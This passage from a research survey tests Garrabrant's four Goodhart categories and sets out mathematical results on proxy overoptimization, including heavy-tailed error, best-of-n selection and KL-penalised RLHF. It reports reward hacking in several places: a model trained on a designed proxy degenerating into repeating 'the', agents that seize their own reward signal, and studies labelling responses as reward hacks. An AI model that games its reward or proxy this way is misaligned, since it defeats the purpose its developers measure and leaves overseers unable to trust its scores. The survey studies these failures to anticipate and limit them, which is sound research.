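# Empirical tests of the four Goodhart categories: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

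## The four categories and what would count as a test of them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start to optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, when schools drill pupils for an exam, the scores go up, but employers can infer less from them about what the pupils know.

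Goodhart's law matters in machine learning because training maximizes a number that is seldom exactly what the designers want. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled people who know how a prediction formula scores them, as a borrower might know a credit-scoring rule, and who alter their data to score better. Other failures happen without cheating, because a process that searches through enough cases will eventually pick one where the measure happens to be wrong.

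In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a post titled *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. We need evidence to tell whether these categories explain the failures that researchers observe or only name them.

Suppose a basketball scout wants able players but cannot observe ability, so the scout selects by height. The goal, V, is what the optimizer wants, which here is ability. The proxy, U, is the measure it optimizes in place of the goal. Here U is the ability score that the scout predicts from each candidate's height, which puts the proxy on the same scale as the goal. The error, X, is the proxy minus the goal, so U = V + X. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours high values of U. The scout applies more of it by picking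 the tallest of a thousand candidates than by picking the tallest of ten.

### Height as a proxy for basketball ability

Garrabrant restated the definitions in MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of a follow-up article, with examples from height and basketball for all four.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of error on selection. A candidate can have a high U because V is high, because X is high, or both, so a scout who selects for U selects for X as well. In Garrabrant's example the best player of the day stood 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. If V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, the expected ability of a candidate who scores u is

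E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of goal and error. With equal variances, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, identify this effect with what statisticians call the optimizer's curse. A scout who takes the winning score at face value will be disappointed, and predictably so.

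Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values so unusual that the ordinary relation between U and V no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A study of basketball players between 5′10″ and 7′ would not have revealed these problems. People that tall are also so rare that all of them could be poor players without noticeably changing the correlation between height and ability in the general population.

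Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy but the goal does not follow, because the two are not causally linked in the right way. In Garrabrant's example, skill is the proxy and height is the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play better basketball, and starts practising basketball. If height is the proxy instead, a coach might order thick-soled shoes for the whole squad, which would raise the players' measured height without improving their play.

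Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with a goal W that competes with V. If that agent knows that somebody is using U to pursue V, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. In Garrabrant's example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height to get a contract from a team that wants to win games.

The shoes and the lie look the same in a table of heights and abilities, but they differ in who acted and why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds its account on this difference. It mainly distinguishes selection, which picks among existing cases, from intervention, which acts to change a case. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection. Causal effects need an intervention by the optimizer, whom the paper calls the regulator. Adversarial effects need another agent, who may either select or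 intervene.

### The subcategories of 2018

Manheim and Garrabrant divided extremal failures in two. In "model insufficiency", one relation holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that fits only the observed range. For example, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well, but selecting for high values leads to a region where the curve has bent away from the line. In a "change in regime", the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, so even a perfect description of the observed range doesn't help there. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. Wadlow's height also looks like a change in regime, because it had a separate medical cause.

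The causal category has three parts, according to where the regulator intervenes:

- **Shared cause.** The regulator acts on something that drives both proxy and goal. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill may raise the scores on two tests at once. The correlation that remains between the tests then depends on other factors and is probably weaker, so further effort guided by one test does less for the other.
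- **Intermediary.** The regulator acts on a variable that lies on the path between goal and proxy. A drug that brings down a fever will improve the thermometer reading and may leave the infection where it was.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher rewrites the grades.

Such failures can happen even when a regulator understood the original relation correctly. For example, someone with a sound model of wind speeds can build so many windmills that the wind changes. This example fits the 2017 definition only loosely, because that definition refers to a non-causal correlation. Later authors have changed the category boundaries again.

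Adversarial cases are divided by where the agent's motive comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and chooses knowing which metric the regulator will use afterwards. A sports agency that knows a scout favors height could offer only the tall players whose contracts pay the agency best, so that the scout's selection serves the agency. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive with an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect the money the authorities paid for dead ones. Breeding cobras changes the causal structure, but Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting harder on the regulator's metric.

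### Statements that evidence could contradict

Definitions alone cannot be wrong about the world. Garrabrant's scheme, however, comes with several statements that can be.

One claim is that a scout who faces only regressional Goodhart should still take the candidate with the highest score. This is correct in the normal case above, because expected ability rises with the score without limit, only more slowly. The top scorer is therefore the best choice, though the scout should expect less ability than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* gives an example which shows that the claim needs a condition. Suppose ability V has a variance of 1 and the proxy equals V plus 10 or V minus 10, with even odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly means an ability of 1, and a score of −8 an ability of 2, so the lower score belongs to the better player. The error here is pure chance, with no change of regime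 and no adversary. Whether the highest score is the best choice therefore depends on how the error is distributed, which can be worked out mathematically before any experiment.

Regressional Goodhart is present in an ordinary bivariate normal distribution, the textbook cloud of points in which two quantities rise together, but extremal Goodhart is absent. E[V | U = u] is a straight line through the origin with a slope below one, which is the regressional effect. Because the line is straight, normally distributed error cannot explain a result in which an experimenter raises the optimization pressure and sees V climb with U and then fall. Either the error has some other distribution or the relation between proxy and goal has changed, and the experimenter still has to find out which.

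Causal Goodhart, by contrast, should disappear when the optimizer selects cases that already have a high U instead of intervening to raise U. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a regulator who only selects, even on a mistaken causal theory, can make regressional or extremal effects worse but cannot get causal ones. This is partly true by definition, since they define the category by intervention, but whether a particular failure is causal is an empirical question. An experimenter can compare outputs in which a feature occurs naturally with outputs in which it has been inserted. If V is higher in the natural group but inserting the feature leaves V unchanged, the feature was a sign of quality and not a cause of it. The two groups need similar values of U, because an intervention that also pushes U far beyond its usual range could produce an extremal failure that looks like a causal one.

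The last statement is the most practical: each category calls for its own remedy.

For regressional error, Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayes estimate, which pulls every noisy score back towards typical values of the goal. In the basketball example, this means reading a score of 4 as an ability of 2. For extremal failures, they discuss quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015. The optimizer starts from a distribution of actions on which the proxy's average error is below some bound c. It keeps only the top fraction f by proxy score and picks from these at random. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f, which is 10 when c is 0.1 and f is 1%. A smaller f permits harder optimization but loosens the guarantee, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering f may seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

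Preventing causal failures requires a correct account of what an action will change. For example, carrying an umbrella does not bring rain, and avoiding extreme values of the proxy would not fix that.

The literature offers less help against adversaries. Demski and Garrabrant treat the problem as open, but Hennessy and Goodhart solve a restricted version of it. Their statistician takes a candidate formula, works out how much manipulation would be worthwhile for each person under it, and chooses the formula that predicts best after that manipulation. If what people lose by lying does not depend on their true values, everybody exaggerates by the same amount and the statistician can subtract a constant. For example, a scout who knows that every candidate adds an inch to their height can subtract an inch. This method requires knowing what the adversary loses by lying, which is hard to know for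 an AI system whose options nobody has listed.

### Four standards for the evidence

Researchers can apply one of the four labels to almost any disappointing result after the fact. Judging the evidence more strictly requires standards that the taxonomy could fail to meet.

**Distinct signatures in data.** If the categories are different mechanisms, they should leave different patterns. The definitions suggest these:

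| Category | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | V keeps rising with U, by a smaller amount | V matches U even among the top scorers |
| Extremal | V follows U over the ordinary range and departs from that pattern at extreme values | The pattern seen in the ordinary range continues at extreme values |
| Causal | V is high where U is naturally high, but does not move when somebody raises U | V is just as low where U is naturally high |
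| Adversarial | The relation weakens when another agent learns of the proxy and has a stake in it | The relation fails equally with no such agent |

The adversarial category is the hardest to find evidence for. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that other agents produce their effects through any of the mechanisms in the other three categories, so a curve of V against U will not reveal an adversary. To detect one, an experimenter has to vary what the agent knows or stands to gain.

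One test of the four categories is whether they help people predict where failures will occur. The taxonomy's founders made some forecasts of this kind. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) expected causal mistakes to appear when developers fully deploy AI systems, not in limited tests beforehand. He thought such mistakes had not appeared already because people typically chose the set of available actions using the causal understanding the task needed, and because test environments were usually very well specified. He added a possible counterexample he had heard secondhand, in which an OpenAI system with free use of a web browser caused odd problems, including a crash of the whole system. Demski and Garrabrant predicted that as optimization power grows, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. The two forecasts are compatible,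 since one concerns the breadth of the environment and the other the strength of the optimizer, but they suggest different timing for causal failures. Neither includes a number or a date, so either would give the taxonomy only modest support if it came true.

The most telling standard is probably whether a remedy works for one category and not another, because people want the scheme to help them find remedies. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, hoped that a consistent classification would lead to solutions for whole classes of problems, including ones nobody has identified yet. Quantilization, which here means picking at random from the top 1% instead of taking the highest scorer, is a clean test. If the only trouble is normally distributed error, as in the regressional category, the random pick has lower expected ability than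 the highest scorer, so quantilizing makes things worse. It makes things better in the extremal category, if the top scorers are all like Wadlow, with scores so extreme that they no longer track ability. A real difference between the two mechanisms should produce opposite effects like these.

The founders' own writings blur the line between the regressional and extremal categories. Manheim expected the strategies against regressional effects to be closely related to those against extremal ones, or useful in the same cases. Demski and Garrabrant say that a Bayesian method in principle handles extremal failures as well as regressional ones, if one can trust its starting assumptions. Manheim was firmer about causal failures, arguing that limiting an AI system's impact on the world would probably not fix them, since the system would estimate its impact with the same mistaken causal model. An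 experiment could refute this claim about a specific remedy.

One test of the categories is whether people who classify the same cases independently agree. If two careful people apply the same definitions to the same case and choose different labels, neither can learn much from the label. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a 2019 critique, proposed a similar project, which would sort a published list of AI systems that exploited their instructions, along with human examples of perverse incentives, into the four categories. Even Demski and Garrabrant were unsure whether an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal belongs under extremal, causal or a possible fifth type.

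The usual statistic for agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. It is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Recent work on AI failures gives some idea of what kappa to expect, though it uses different labels from Garrabrant's. For *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people independently judged 120 items, deciding, for example, whether a response was a reward hack (a high score won in a way that defeats the purpose of the score). They agreed on 111, for a kappa of 0.85. In the two hardest groups, which had only 15 items each, kappa was 0.33 and 0.44.

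Choosing among kinds of failure is harder than answering yes or no. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents reflect on their mistakes, two AI models sorted failures into types, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. *BenchTrace* attributes the lowest values to tasks with more complicated lists of types. Human experts then settled the conflicts, which made the dataset cleaner but added no evidence of independent agreement. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of agent reliability, four AI judges scored the same 2,272 runs and agreed more on which runs were more suspicious than on which category each belonged to. Given these results, a kappa of about 0.8 for the four Goodhart labels would be impressive, and 0.4 would be ordinary.

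### How a taxonomy can fail and still be useful

Psychiatry has had this problem for decades, because its diagnoses mostly describe symptoms whose causes are unknown. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of the two main diagnostic manuals, distinguishes reliability (freedom from errors of measurement), validity (whether a test captures what it is supposed to) and utility. Reliability sets a ceiling on validity, so a diagnosis that doctors can't agree on has limited validity. Good agreement doesn't establish validity, though, because doctors can apply a label consistently even if it corresponds to no single disorder. Utility comes in degrees and depends partly on the setting.

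According to *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept of Bipolar Disorder* (2025), the most common way to show that a diagnostic category is more than a convention is to look for features outside its definition, such as the course of the illness or the response to treatment. The Goodhart categories can be tested in much the same way. Failures labelled "causal" involve an intervention by definition, so a test of that category would have to show something further, such as that these failures respond to one remedy and resist another.

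A classification can become more reliable without being shown to be valid. *Clusters, lines and webs*, an article on diagnosis from a clinician's point of view, reports that the modern manuals made diagnoses more reliable but left the validity of the categories unsettled. The eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases dropped the traditional subtypes of schizophrenia, for lack of evidence that they predicted much or guided treatment, and replaced them with severity scales for six groups of symptoms.

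The Goodhart categories could fail a test of agreement even if the mechanisms are real. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, so two people who must each choose a single label for a mixed case will sometimes choose differently. An experiment that isolates one mechanism could still show that it exists. The categories could also fail to predict what will go wrong and still be useful as a checklist. An engineer may catch a fault that a general warning about metrics would have missed by asking whether the score is noisy, whether the system has left the range of its data, whether it is producing the signs of success without the substance, and whether anybody gains by fooling it. A more damaging result would be that the same fix works equally well whatever the label, because an engineer would then have no practical reason to work out which label applied.

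## Mathematical results on what random error alone can cause

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four categories to study mathematically, because it needs only a goal V and an error X that is independent of it. Independence means, for example, that a player's ability can't be used to predict the error in the player's score. We can then calculate how V changes as selection on U = V + X gets stricter. The change depends on the shape of the error's distribution, and for some shapes V rises at first and then falls.

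### Normally distributed error

When V and X are both normal, the formula for basketball ability extends to any pair of averages:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V has a variance of 4 and X has a variance of 1, the fraction is 4/5, so a candidate whose proxy is 10 above its mean has an expected goal 8 above its mean.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this formula to interpret experiments with reward models, which are trained models that score outputs in place of human judges. They proved the formula for a normally distributed goal with normally distributed error, and an approximate version for a normally distributed goal with error of any distribution, provided the error stays within a very narrow range. In their experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy and then fell. Normal error alone cannot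 cause this, so they concluded that either the error had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They expected the extremal kind to be mainly responsible, but error that isn't normally distributed can explain more than one might think.

### An error that is usually zero

Suppose a scout correctly rates every player 0, 1 or 2, and each rating is equally common. A clerk copies the ratings into a table and one time in ten types a stray 1 in front, so 0 becomes 10, 1 becomes 11 and 2 becomes 12. In the notation above, V is the scout's rating and X is the error the clerk adds, which is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The clerk's slips don't depend on the player, so X is independent of V.

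| Players kept | Share of all players | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1.00 |
| U ≥ 1 | 70% | 1.43 |
| U ≥ 2 | 40% | 1.75 |
| U ≥ 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| U ≥ 11 | 6.7% | 1.50 |
| U = 12 | 3.3% | 2.00 |

Raising the cut-off to 2 removes weaker players, so the average skill of those left rises. Raising it to 10 removes every player whose rating the clerk copied correctly. The remaining players passed only because of typing errors, and since those errors are random, these players are no better on average than the whole population. Independent error alone therefore makes average skill rise and then fall, without any change of regime, intervention or adversary.

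V recovers at the top of the table because the error cannot exceed 10. Once every remaining player has the largest possible error, only better players can score higher. If the clerk sometimes added 100 or 1,000 as well, V would fall again after each recovery.

The effect is milder in best-of-n sampling, where the optimizer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. The expected V is 1 for a single draw, rises to 1.55 when n is 5, falls to 1.45 when n is 14, and then climbs towards 2.

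### Light and heavy tails

The outcome generally depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed. Power laws are heavy-tailed because doubling x only divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed number.

If the goal V and the error are both standard normal, the most likely way for them to sum to 20 is 10 + 10, because each extra unit in either one lowers its probability by a larger factor than the one before. If both follow the same power law, the most likely way is one ordinary value and one close to 20. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the extreme part is nearly always the error, so a very high score carries almost no information about V.

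*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two such theorems. In both, optimizing means keeping only the cases where U is above a threshold t, then raising t.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean. X is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by a clear margin, so that the ratio of the two tail probabilities still goes to zero after multiplication by t^p, for some p above 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows.
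- **Light-tailed error.** V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. The chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although V only ends up at the same level as it would have with no optimization.

Exponential error meets neither set of conditions, because the chance of exceeding t + 1 is always the same fraction of the chance of exceeding t. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out this case in *Whether or Where?* for a goal with a minimum and a maximum. With Laplace error, which is exponential in both directions, V levels off between its average and its maximum. With normal error V rises to its maximum, and with heavy-tailed error it returns to its average.

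They also found that a higher score never means a lower expected V, whatever the distribution of the goal, if and only if the error is log-concave. This means that the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards. Normal, Laplace and uniform errors are all log-concave. For any error that is not, there is a goal with just two possible values for which a higher score sometimes means a lower expected V. The clerk's errors are not log-concave, since an error of 10 is possible and an error of 5 is not.

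### Simulated best-of-n selection

These theorems describe a limit that real optimizers don't reach, so Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials. They drew V from either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. A t-distribution is bell-shaped with power-law tails, which are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom. The standard deviation was 2 for V and 1 for X, which makes the correlation between proxy and goal about 0.89.

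With normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal error or t-distributed error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, V peaked and began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six combinations of goal and error. The sixth combined the heavier-tailed goal with the t-distributed error with 5 degrees of freedom, which has the lighter tails of the two. Kwa and colleagues put its peak near 100,000, slightly beyond the largest n they say they tried. With Lévy-distributed error, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, V never rose significantly above zero.

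Gui and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a uniform goal. When the errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, V began to fall before n reached 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at 512, so an experimenter who stopped there would have mistaken the error for a light-tailed one. Gui and colleagues' own theorem implies that V must eventually return to its average, but it does so slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/ν) for ν degrees of freedom. At n = 512 that factor is about 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30.

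A rare flaw is just as hard to detect. Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores barely affects best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so finding a flaw in the top 0.01% of scores takes about 10,000 draws. They also found that a better correlation between proxy and goal delays the decline but does not prevent it.

### Training under a KL penalty

Developers usually do more than pick from samples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, and they subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is normally based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will not produce the outputs that the reward model misjudges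 most.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when the proxy is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original policy as small as you like. It behaves almost exactly like the original policy, but on rare occasions it produces an output with an enormous score.

A calculation shows why this requires little KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that produces scores above a million instead needs them only once in 100,000 outputs for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. For a standard normal proxy, the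 first policy would require about 5,000 nats and the second about 5 million.

This result doesn't assume independence. If V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence keeps V's average near its starting level even when the proxy rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues also proved a favourable result that does assume independence. If V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the best policy's V grows without limit as the penalty shrinks towards zero, provided a best policy exists at each step.

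Neither theorem shows what training will do. Kwa and colleagues note that the bad policies are only one of many families of policies with high reward, and that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. A language model with a limited output length has a finite number of possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range.

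To test whether training would find such a policy, they treated a reward model's score as the true goal and created a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on this proxy, with a controller that adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model wrote little except "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. Because the experimenters designed the bonus, the result shows that training can find this failure when it is available, but not how often it is available with ordinary reward models.

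Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proposed replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a rare output is made much more common. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for scores above 1,000 and 18.4 for scores above a million, so it rises with the score threshold, whereas the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues proved that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average reward can rise when the reward's tail shrinks like exp(−x^θ), which covers many heavy tails but not power laws. They also showed that best-of-n can raise the proxy only slowly in this setting, by an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ). Both bounds rule out a runaway proxy score, but they do not guarantee that V improves.

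### Weak, strong and benign regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same problem by asking how the correlation between U and V among the top scorers changes as that group shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

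In this example, the goal V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and candidates are selected on a score equal to V plus random error. If the error is exponential, the average V of those selected rises to a plateau as the minimum score increases. If the error follows a power law, average V rises, then falls sharply and ends at its original value. A weak candidate needs a larger error than a strong one to reach a given score, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Weak candidates who reach the score therefore overshoot it by more on average, so score and V are negatively correlated among the top scorers, and the very highest are slightly more likely to be weak.

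El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a rule of thumb that if ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller top fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 would then allow selecting only about the top half, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too cautious as a general rule. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the formula would also have allowed only the top half, yet V kept improving until n was around 100 or more, because the goals had no upper limit and so exceptional candidates existed. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example with a power-law goal and a heavier-tailed error, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

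They also found numerically that, for an evenly spread goal with lognormal error, V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They had no proof and warned that the computation might be unreliable. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies here because lognormal error is subexponential and the goal has a maximum. It implies that V must eventually return to its average, so the second rise is either temporary or a numerical mistake.

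*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and redefines the terms by what happens to V itself. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation among top scorers vanishes but V still goes to its maximum. It is weak if V stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if V goes to its minimum. The same case can therefore have different labels in the two papers.

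| Goal and error | V as selection gets stricter | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Evenly spread goal, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Evenly spread goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger when V is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

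In the normal case, the correlation between score and V drifts to zero among the top scorers because their scores are all similar, even though V keeps improving. Correlation alone is therefore a poor warning sign.

### Consequences for the regressional category

The clerk's table, like the example in *Embedded Agency*, is a counterexample to the rule of choosing the highest score. The correct rule is to choose the highest expected V given the score, which requires knowing the distribution of the error. For log-concave errors, the two rules give the same choice.

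A falling goal is not enough to diagnose extremal Goodhart, because heavy-tailed independent error produces the same curve even though the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere.

Whether a remedy works doesn't reliably distinguish regressional from extremal failures either. Quantilization, which picks at random from a top fraction, is not a clean test for extremal failures, because making it less selective also helps in the clerk's table, where the failure is purely regressional. A random pick from the top 40% there has an average ability of 1.75, compared with 1 for a random pick from the top 10%.

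Independent error still differs from dependent error in one way, which is that it can never make selection above a threshold worse than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier post with much of the same mathematics, gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at any value x, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of V can only raise its average or leave it unchanged. Since this is true for every x, it is true overall. The argument extends to any method, such as best-of-n, that favours higher scores and ignores everything else about a candidate. If V falls below its starting level under such a method, the error cannot be independent of the goal. A decline that stops above the starting level could come from either kind of error.

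### Errors that depend on the goal

The obvious objection to these results is that real errors are rarely independent of the quality being measured. For example, a teacher impressed by confident prose will probably overrate a bad essay by more than a good one.

Kwa and colleagues agree that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and think this could explain why Gao and colleagues saw V fall. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, and light-tailed error should not make V fall if it is independent. They suggest that a model trained towards high error may produce features that people actively dislike, in which case the error would not be independent of the goal. They also mention that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

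Kwa and colleagues warn that natural-looking substitutes for independence don't work. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. Optimization still fails to raise V indefinitely. A score of 10 could come from a perfectly measured V of 10, which has a chance of less than one in 10²³, or from an ordinary candidate, with V between −1 and 1, and an error about five standard deviations out, which is vastly more likely. The optimizer therefore misses exceptional candidates because the proxy measures them more accurately. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, because normal error still favours the best of the ordinary candidates, but this doesn't change their conclusion.

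Dependence does less damage when goal and error are jointly normal. With variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that V grows like (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the selection threshold when a > b. With variances of 4 and 1, that fraction is 0.8 when c = 0, about 0.71 when c = 1, and 1 when c = −1. A negative covariance helps because a high score then requires a goal value large enough to offset a low error. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed, but their proof covers only the jointly normal case.

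Gui and colleagues showed that light-tailed errors can easily behave otherwise. They proved that if the spread of a normal error varies with the goal V, extreme scores come from the values of V where the spread is largest. Suppose half the candidates are good (V = 1) and have an error with standard deviation 1, while the other half are bad (V = −1) and have an error with standard deviation 2. At a score of 1, about 77% of candidates are good, but at a score of 4 only 34% are. At a score of 10 almost none are, because a good candidate needs an error of 9 standard deviations to score that high and a bad one needs only 5.5. In the most severe case they simulated with this kind of error, best-of-n ended up worse than a random choice.

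El-Mhamdi and Hoang took this further and built a case in which V falls without limit, although the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of V. Only the heaviness of the error's tail changes, and the tail is heaviest where V is lowest. They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best proxy score had a true value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The error came entirely from one wrong parameter in the designers' model of the user, with no added random noise, so this failure is closer to a causal or extremal one than to a regressional one.

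*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from such results that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that developers should accept a limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The argument for a limit has some support, since Gui and colleagues proved that data from a finite pool of candidates cannot guarantee continued improvement beyond the size of that pool. The mathematics does not establish that strong effects are the default, because the theorems show only what follows from a given kind of error. Finding out which kind is common requires measuring real proxies.

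## Mathematical models of the extremal, causal and adversarial categories

Independent error gives the regressional category an exact definition. The other three need more than a distribution for the error.

### Extremal: a limit on what is possible

Garrabrant's abstract example of extremal Goodhart starts with a bivariate normal distribution of U and V and keeps only the points inside a circle, where U² + V² is less than some number n. The usual correlation holds for ordinary points, but U can get close to its upper limit of √n only where V is close to zero.

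Suppose U and V each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5.

| Proxy U | Average V without the circle | Average V with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The limit would be hard to detect in ordinary data, because a candidate with U above 3.7 occurs only about once in 19,000 draws, and one above 4.5 about once in 130 million.

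V ends at 0, its average in the whole population, as it does with heavy-tailed independent error. At least in this example, the spread of V distinguishes the two mechanisms. Near the edge of the circle every candidate has a V close to 0, but under heavy-tailed error the top scorers come to resemble a random sample of the population, with both high and low values of V.

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote an equation for each of their two extremal subtypes. For model insufficiency it is U(s) = V(s) + V′(s), where s is a state of the world and V′ is the simplified model's error. Any proxy satisfies this equation, because V′ can be defined as U − V. The accompanying description adds a testable requirement that V′ be small in the region the regulator has observed and larger in the region that selection moves toward. For example, let U = s and V = s − s²/100. Up to s = 5 the two differ by at most 0.25,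 but V peaks at s = 50 and returns to zero at s = 100.

In the model of a change in regime, the goal V equals U + x while the metric U is at most a, and U + y beyond that. If x and y are constants, the failure is milder than the name suggests. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −5, V drops from 10 to about 5 just past the boundary, then climbs again and passes 10 once U exceeds 15, so an optimizer that gets beyond 15 does better than one that stops at 10. For lasting harm, the relation has to reverse direction, as it does in the model in Manheim (2018), *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, where pushing the metric past the boundary lowers the goal.

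### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. In their model, a person values every attribute of the world, but the AI system's proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

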